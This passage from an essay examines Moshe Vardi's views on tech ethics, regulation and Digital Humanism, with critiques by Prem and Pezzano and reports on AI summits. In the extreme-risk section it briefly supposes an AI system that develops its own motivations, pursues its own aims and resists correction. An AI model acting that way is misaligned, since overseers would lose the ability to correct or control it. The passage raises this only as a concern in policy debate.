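Vardi repeated the argument of the Gödel Lecture, partly in the same words, in a June 2022 talk called "Ethics Washing in AI". The abstract, which Hosgood (2022) posted in *Moshe Vardi*, defines ethics washing as "fabricating or exaggerating a company's interest in equitable AI systems". One example is a company that promotes "AI for good" while selling surveillance technology to governments. The talk adds a political reason for his suspicion of ethics, which is that a company's ethics programme may reassure the public even if it is too weak to change the company's conduct.

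But his position had already begun to shift. In *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, published in March 2022, Vardi wrote that surveillance capitalism was legal and profitable, "but it is unethical". Three years earlier he had dismissed that criticism as misguided. He appealed to the ACM's code of ethics, under which computing professionals should consistently support the public good. He also criticized his own society. Google had pushed out Timnit Gebru, a leader of its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and then fired her colleague Margaret Mitchell. An ACM conference on fairness suspended Google's sponsorship, but Google still supported the million-dollar prize that goes with the ACM's Turing Award. Vardi asked how the ACM could apply its code to people who lead such companies.

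Vardi reused much of that column in a 2023 paper, *How To Be An Ethical Technologist*, and gave the argument a firmer principle. He argued that profits drive corporations and people build machines, so those who talk of "corporate responsibility" and "machine ethics" are looking for ethics in the wrong place. Instead, "we should expect people to act ethically", including academics, because companies build on their research and hire their students.

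Vardi answered the question in his title by repeating the principle in the ACM's code that technologists should reflect on the wider effects of their work and support the public good. The principle is clear, but he offered little help in applying it and did not say what an engineer should do when the employer disagrees.

In his January 2025 column *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, Vardi withdrew part of what he had written six years earlier. He still thought he had been right to call for laws and regulation, but he no longer denied that there was a crisis, writing, "I now believe we do have an ethics crisis in computing". He saw it as a failure of the workforce, because people at the largest technology companies were not asking themselves whether they should work there.

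His own answer to that question was "It depends". He thought most people would agree that working for a tobacco company is unethical, and he left readers to decide how far the comparison held. His main case was Uber under its co-founder Travis Kalanick. Vardi quoted a *Wired* report that the company in that period skirted regulations, shrugged off safety issues and had a workplace rife with sexual harassment. He wrote that many employees did not know about this, but many did and stayed. A whistleblower leaked more than 124,000 company files, but not until 2022.

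Vardi presented his charge against Big Tech's workers as a belief, without a survey or any other measure of how many had doubts. Gebru and Mitchell, whom he had written about, did ask hard questions and lost their jobs. The journalist John Markoff, in his letter on the 2018 column, had also mentioned the Google employees who revolted against a Pentagon AI project. These cases suggest that some employees keep quiet because speaking up is risky, though they do not show that most have doubts. Better legal protection would help those who keep quiet more than another appeal to conscience.

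In his July 2026 column "Whither Computing?" in *Communications of the ACM*, Vardi wrote of an image crisis in which people see computing as having become "evil". He asked the ACM to hold a "deep conversation" about the future of the profession, modelled on the task force on software jobs that he had co-chaired twenty years earlier.

### Four of the Manifesto's demands

Vardi and the Manifesto are closest on regulation. The Manifesto calls for laws that make software fair, accountable and transparent. Vardi has wanted laws throughout, and he gives a reason that the Manifesto does not, which is that a company will not give up a business that is both legal and profitable. They differ in emphasis on who should take part. In Vardi and Steffen, he says that a regulatory agency for AI should include lawyers and philosophers as well as technical experts. The Manifesto wants laws to follow from broad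 public debate, and TU Wien's plain-language version asks for public involvement, "not only experts in labs or boardrooms". The two positions are compatible, since an expert agency could work under laws that the public had debated.

The Manifesto and Vardi make the same demand about monopolies for different reasons. The Manifesto objects to concentrated market power and stifled innovation. Vardi agrees that technology companies have too much power, and in his 2025 column he recalled having argued that it "must be curtailed". But the harm he describes most fully comes from the advertising business, and more competition would not necessarily reduce it. If a regulator split one surveillance company into three, all three might go on collecting data. He also told Steffen that society may need to "slow down risky innovation", because innovation is only a means to human welfare. The two positions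 would conflict if breaking up a monopoly led its successors to compete by innovating faster.

Vardi's view of practitioners' responsibility has moved closer to the Manifesto's and then gone further. The Manifesto holds that practitioners everywhere share responsibility for the effects of information technology. At the start of 2019 Vardi was playing down ethics as a remedy, although he was criticizing the outcry over companies more than the idea that engineers have duties. By July he was writing of "joint responsibility". In 2025 he asked whether some practitioners should leave their jobs, a question the Manifesto does not raise. This is in tension with another of his arguments. He told Steffen that industries avoid regulation by presenting problems of the whole society as matters of personal choice, citing plastic recycling as an example. Treating resignation as an ethical duty could help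 technology companies in the same way, since they can replace employees who leave. Vardi's position is consistent only because he also asks for laws.

The conflict seems to be over education. The Manifesto calls for curricula that combine engineering with the humanities and social sciences, and Vardi criticised universities for answering a political problem with ethics courses. Yet he helped design a course on the ethics of technology at Rice. Instead of taking a final exam, students write an essay on their own professional responsibility. In 2021, the year of the Gödel Lecture, he and a colleague, Ferreira, published a paper on teaching social justice in computer science.

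Vardi told Steffen he disliked the usual courses because they don't cover what a well-made and honestly sold product may do to society. They teach business students not to cheat, lie or steal, and engineers that a bridge should stand up. He wanted discussion of the public good to begin "from a very early age", and complained that his own civics classes had described the branches of government without asking what they were for. The Manifesto similarly calls for schools to teach the social effects of computing.

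His criticism therefore does not apply to the Manifesto's text, which asks for laws as well as a broad education. But what he warned about could still happen if universities introduce the courses and governments do not pass the laws. A university can start a course within a year or two, while a law against a profitable business has to get past an industry that, as he noted in 2019, had lobbied successfully against such laws for decades.

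### Prem and the boundary between people and machines

Vardi and the Manifesto both put people at the centre, and two philosophical articles from 2024 question that starting point. *Principles of digital humanism* (Prem, 2024), by Erich Prem of the University of Vienna, a member of the movement who co-edited its first book, reviews the old complaints against humanism. One is the charge of European superiority, which the movement's first book had already acknowledged. Critics also say that humanists often had a white male academic in mind when they wrote of "the human", neglected animals and the environment, and put too much emphasis on the individual. The charge of European bias has some force against the Manifesto, since by Prem's account its academic authors came from universities in five European countries and the United States.

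Prem's deepest objection is what he calls "an inherent paradox". Computer science describes the world in numbers and rules, and it can describe living beings the same way. Under that description, people and machines do not differ in kind. Digital humanists use this science but want to reserve a special place for people, so they need to say where the boundary lies, which Prem thinks remains a challenge. They cannot simply adopt the answer of older humanists, because a standard drawn from life before computers may no longer fit people whom technology has changed.

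Prem does not conclude that the movement should give up, and classes it as "critical post-humanism", a humanism that has learned from the objections to its colonial and individualist past. He has no sympathy for the other kind of post-humanist, who expects a superior AI to make people obsolete. He suggests focusing less on the traits that make humans unique and more on care, the Latin *humanitas*, for the people and societies that technology affects. This makes the boundary between humans and machines less important, but he keeps it, since one of his five principles summarizing the movement is that machines are not people.

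Vardi told Steffen that "humans are intrinsically sacred" and, in the same interview, that the brain is a biological machine. He was not replying to Prem, but together the two statements imply an answer that he did not spell out. People can have a special worth even if they are machines, so nobody needs to find the boundary in the way they work. This answer depends entirely on the claim that humans are sacred, for which Vardi gave no reason. He also said he would not bet against building human-level intelligence from other materials, so he would have to explain why the biological machine is sacred and the other is not.

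Vardi has a better answer on individualism, though again he did not address it to Prem. He returns to the public good throughout his later columns, and he called Margaret Thatcher's remark that there is no such thing as society "horrendous". His view of the environment is open to the objection, because he worries about a burning planet on the grounds that "we're not going to survive", which is still a concern about people.

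Prem writes that the movement has proposed few technical alternatives, and that interested companies reinterpret it as a matter of convenient, inclusive interfaces but find it harder to accept limits on their own power. This is very close to what Vardi calls ethics washing, and it supports his view that companies will leave out the demands that most need a law.

### Pezzano and the bookish mind

Giacomo Pezzano (2024), a philosopher at the University of Turin, asks in *Are we done with (Wordy) manifestos?* whether manifestos are the right method. He examines the Vienna Manifesto together with the *Onlife Manifesto*, an earlier European statement on life in a connected world. He favours an "introverted" digital humanism, which studies how digital technology can "re-humanize us" and in particular change how we think, over an "extroverted" one, which tries to make technology more human.

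He starts from the claim that human reason depends on the media people use. Traditional humanism and its ideas of private and public reasoning grew up around the book, and digital media could likewise give rise to a new humanism. He associates the book with a mind that reconstructs things from symbols, and the video game with one that learns by perceiving and acting in a simulated world. Pigou's two roads can illustrate the difference. A reader works out the traffic jam from a description, while a player could take the short road, cause the jam and get stuck in it.

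If Pezzano is right, the Manifesto has a serious problem, because human reason has never been free of technology's influence and so cannot judge it from outside. A technology had already shaped the minds of the humanists admired in the Manifesto, and few would call that a loss. On this view, a written list of principles is another product of the book and may overlook what other media can teach.

The Manifesto arguably accepts the premise already, since it describes people and technology as developing together. Vardi accepts it too. He told Steffen that cooking with fire had shrunk the human jaw, and he said he did not use ChatGPT because "for me, writing is thinking". He agrees with Pezzano that thought depends on its medium but draws the opposite lesson, that a medium which supports thought deserves protection.

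Vardi's argument about law suggests another reply to Pezzano, though Vardi has not made it himself. Even if media form the mind, a particular medium may not form it well. A game that trains judgement may use the same techniques as one designed to keep children playing so that they see advertisements. Which kind a company builds depends largely on what it can sell legally and at a profit, and players cannot change that by thinking differently about the game. Pezzano's inward question is worth asking, but someone also has to write the rules for the companies that make the games.

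## Artificial intelligence in Vardi's Digital Humanism work, 2023 to 2026

AI moved to the top of the Digital Humanism movement's agenda after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The Digital Humanism Initiative had held lectures on AI before, but in March 2023 it invited the AI critic Gary Marcus to speak on ChatGPT and then held a second session on its own statement about the chatbot, according to its *News, Events, and Highlights*. In that statement, the initiative (2023) called ChatGPT an "unexpected, but welcome, occasion" to explain such tools and their risks to the public and policy-makers.

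Vardi's worry about AI goes back to 2011, when IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* People had expected for years that a computer would win at chess, but Watson surprised him. He began to think that powerful AI might be closer than he had assumed. In Vardi and Steffen, he says he has been "somewhat of a Cassandra" ever since.

### The 2023 summit

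The initiative held a Digital Humanism Summit in Vienna from 3 to 5 July 2023. Its partners included the Institute for Human Sciences (IWM) in Vienna and a network at Bard College's Hannah Arendt Center (HAC). Over 60 people attended from universities, civil society, the United Nations and the European Commission, according to the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Digital Humanism Summit on AI and Democracy* (2023). The organisers wrote in Bard HAC's *Digital Humanism Summit on AI and Democratic Sustainability* that they feared an "enormous concentration of power" over AI in large technology companies and were also uneasy about control by government bureaucracies.

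Vardi gave the opening talk, "Artificial Intelligence: Past and Present". Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award winner who works on checking that systems behave correctly, followed with "Artificial Intelligence: Today and Tomorrow". The Digital Humanism Initiative's notes on their session begin with the history of "calculus and computing up to generative AI", which fits Vardi's title, followed by the point that ethics may distract from the issue of power. This point is unattributed, but Vardi had been arguing something similar since 2019.

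On the last day, the Digital Humanism Initiative (2023) published a statement on generative AI and democracy. It argued that social media algorithms already spread false news for profit, and that AI would add counterfeit humans who tell each voter what that voter cares about. People would then probably stop believing anything, which the Initiative called "the radical loss of a common world". It made this prediction before a run of important elections and cited no data for it.

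Two of the recommendations are for governments. When they meet to discuss AI regulation, they should consider its effect on democracy together with the power of large technology companies. They should also remove or reform the laws that shield these companies from liability, such as Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act. The initiative pledged to organise citizens' assemblies and online deliberation, and invited others to join.

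The proposal on liability is the most concrete, and Vardi prefers this kind of remedy because it would make a profitable practice expensive. But Section 230 protects companies from liability for content that someone else provides. It may not protect a company whose own model generates a falsehood, so reform would mainly affect the platforms that spread such falsehoods. The recommendations on concentrated power, the organisers' first worry, are weaker than the discussion was. The summit's notes include breaking up companies "if necessary", while the statement contains only a request that governments focus on the question.

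Nobody signed the statement individually, and Vardi was not on the summit's steering committee, so there is no basis for crediting him with its wording.

### Vardi on extreme risk

The July statement opens by warning that concern about AI as an existential threat "should not distract us from the immediate dangers at hand". Vardi has publicly taken that threat seriously. He is listed as a signatory of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It also asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and whether we should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". The question about jobs is close to Vardi's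 belief that people need work.

It is unclear from his signature alone which of these fears led him to sign. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec questioned 37 signatories for Communications of the ACM and found that many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and that existential risk was not their main concern.

Vardi answers more clearly in Vardi and Steffen, where he says that nobody knows whether a machine as intelligent as a person would "just sit there and wait for instructions" or "develop its own motivations", and that this is why he wants to slow down. He does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe or describe how one might happen. His argument for caution rests on uncertainty, so one can accept it without believing that disaster is likely.

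Vardi's model for regulating AI is nuclear technology, where he says people "immediately recognized the potential dangers" and made rules. But the United States dropped two atomic bombs before such rules existed. The biologists at Asilomar, whose foresight he praised in 2019, are a better precedent.

Vardi distinguishes slowing down from central planning. He told Steffen that communism had tried to steer society in a chosen direction and had become a disaster, so people should be modest about what they can direct. He asks for "forward-looking laws" against risks that people can foresee. Such laws are one way to follow the Manifesto's broader call to shape technology according to human values and needs.

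Vardi is closer to the July statement than its first sentence suggests. Most of the harms he described to Steffen are present ones, such as political polarisation and the mental health of children with smartphones, and he wants regulation for those too. The right remedy depends on the kind of harm. Liability can work for fake videos because a court can act after the first harm and deter the next. If a system could pursue its own aims and resist correction, the first harm might be too large to deal with afterwards, and it would make sense to limit development beforehand, which the statement does not propose.

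### A glide and not a shift

By late 2024 the movement was asking how AI was changing computer science. A workshop on 28 and 29 November considered whether the field might be moving from logic and certainty to probability. IWM's *A Paradigm Shift in Computer Science?* lists Vardi as the first speaker on the second day.

Vardi answered that it was "a paradigm glide, not paradigm shift". The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm shift" to mean the replacement of a science's basic ideas, such as when astronomers put the sun rather than the earth at the centre. In the slides for his talk, also called *A Paradigm Shift in Computer Science?*, Vardi accepted that progress in machine learning had been revolutionary, but he thought that learning from data refines the older science of models and logic rather than replacing it. Similarly, physicists have newer theories than Newton's, but engineers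 still used Newton's mechanics to send people to the moon.

Vardi's example was driverless cars, where a learned system can recognise a stop sign but deciding whether to stop there requires reasoning. Using data alone to show that a car is safe might take a billion miles of driving, while a million could be enough if engineers combine the data with a logical model. Vardi also pointed to progress in his own field on satisfiability solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a long list of logical conditions true at the same time. They can now handle millions of variables, and software companies use them to find errors.

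Some of his other evidence has become less convincing. He cited press reports from that month that the leading laboratories were getting smaller gains from larger models, and an October 2024 study that found "no evidence of formal reasoning" in language models. The models kept improving, and two years later Vardi described doctoral students in mathematical fields who wondered what place AI would leave them. His thesis does not depend on those reports, because a new method can refine an old one without reaching a limit.

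TU Wien's slides from the workshop's final session attribute a harsher view to Vardi, "AI in Science is dangerous and limiting". His own slides contain neither the phrase nor the claim, so it may be someone's summary of a remark he made in discussion. One of his first examples was AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and whose developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so he was not dismissing AI as a scientific tool.

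The danger Vardi did describe is that AI research is moving from universities to Big Tech, which he called "the real paradigm shift". The US National Science Foundation, which funds about 80 percent of American academic computer science, had roughly $1.5 billion for computing in 2024. A Google executive had said the company would spend over $100 billion on AI. The figures are not directly comparable, since one is a yearly research budget and the other is a company's total spending over an unstated period, but the gap is very large. Vardi argued that universities are supposed to serve the common good, while companies put profit first.

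In one of his examples, the quality of the science was also in question. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a learning system had designed chip layouts better than simulated annealing, the older search method that Vardi had used in his argument about sex. Other papers cited it more than 600 times. Igor Markov argued in 2024 that errors had "substantially undermined" the paper, which Google's researchers dispute. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the comparison because it used Google's own chip designs, which they do not have. That is a good reason to want strong research outside companies, though it has more to do with secrecy than with AI.

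### The 2025 keynote and after

Vardi returned to Vienna for the Digital Humanism Conference of 26 to 28 May 2025. He and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor known for his work on internet law, gave the keynote session recorded in Digital Humanism's *AI and Democracy with Lawrence Lessig and Moshe Y. Vardi* (2025). The journalist Claudia Zettel hosted the session, which was about what happens "when AI dictates the rules of democracy" and how democratic institutions should react, according to the Digital Humanism Conference (2025).

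That November the initiative held its first research conference, and CAIML, TU Wien's centre for AI and machine learning, lists Vardi as a committee member. He has been less visible in the movement in 2026. He was not among the 23 participants in Schloss Dagstuhl's *The Role of Computer Science in the New World* (2026), a March workshop in Germany that used Digital Humanism as its framework and planned a new manifesto. The organisers treated as fact the paradigm shift he had disputed, but they shared his concern that private companies now drive much of the technology. He was also not a speaker at TU Wien DIGHUM's *The Future of Computer Science in Academia* (2026), an October online panel on a subject he had spoken about in Vienna two years earlier.

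### "The complicated part is us"

Vardi gave his fullest recent account of AI in an interview that never mentions Digital Humanism, although its main idea fits the movement. Blizovsky (2026) interviewed him in Hebrew on 4 October for the Israeli science website Hayadan. "The complicated part is us", Vardi said, meaning that human needs, economic incentives and social reactions will determine what AI does to the world. He thinks science fiction writers often understood this better than computer scientists. He reads Isaac Asimov's stories, known for their three laws of robotics, as being about what happens when simple rules meet complicated people.

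Vardi expects AI to have a much greater effect than the Internet, but he also fears that investment in it is a bubble that could do serious economic damage if it burst. He considers these views compatible because people tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The dot-com crash ruined many investors, but the Internet still went on to change commerce and daily life. Vardi told Blizovsky that he is no expert on business and relies partly on the financial press, so his opinion adds little to the evidence for a bubble.

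His comments on data centres, the large computing sites that AI needs, were better supported. Residents in the United States are opposing data centres in or near their towns, and Vardi noted that the opposition comes from more than one political camp. The promised benefits of AI are general and mostly in the future, while nearby residents have to live with the data centres now. He would like companies to develop models that use less energy and to say which problems they mean to solve, and he said he would vote "with twenty fingers" for curing cancer.

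Vardi admitted that he had misjudged the order in which jobs would be threatened. He had expected drivers to be among the first to lose their jobs and mathematicians among the last, but driverless cars have spread more slowly than he thought, and young theorists are now worried. He tells them to be flexible and agile, which is sensible advice for an individual but does not replace the collective action he calls for elsewhere.

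### Who makes the decision

The Manifesto, as TU Wien publishes it, reserves decisions that could affect human rights for humans and allows automated systems only to support them. Vardi co-signed that principle but has not defended it at length. He told Steffen what he would want from a machine's advice: "I do not need explanations. I need justifications." His workshop slides a year later called explainable AI "a must", which seems to contradict this, but they specified that explanations should be high-level and logical. In both places he wants reasons that a person can judge, without which human approval of a recommendation would be only a formality.

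Suppose a state runs a pilot in which an AI issues new acne prescriptions, from a short approved list, without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and, for the next 400, reviews them after they are issued. After that, the physician checks only a weekly sample. This is hard to reconcile with the principle from the 101st patient on, because the AI makes the decision and a physician reviews it later, if at all.

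A defender of the pilot could say that acne treatments from a short approved list do not affect anyone's rights. The Manifesto does not define when rights are at stake, and Vardi's favourite example, driverless cars, makes the problem worse. He hopes they will save many lives, but a car cannot wait for a human to approve its braking, so a strict reading of the principle would forbid it. A workable version would let machines make individual choices within rules set by people, who would answer for the results, but this is weaker than the Manifesto's principle.

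One reason to leave decisions to humans is that machines, according to the 2023 summit's notes, cannot abstract and have no awareness of their situation. That reason weakens as machines improve. Accountability is a stronger reason, and Vardi presses it when he responds to the phrase "responsible AI" by asking, "Who is responsible?" Even if a model improved, a patient could not sue it and voters could not remove it.

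The principle is less useful on employment. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that professionals had done for pay, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time, and later agents have done better.

Most freelance work of this kind involves no decisions about other people's rights, so a company could replace all its freelancers and still comply with the principle, as long as a human decided to replace them.
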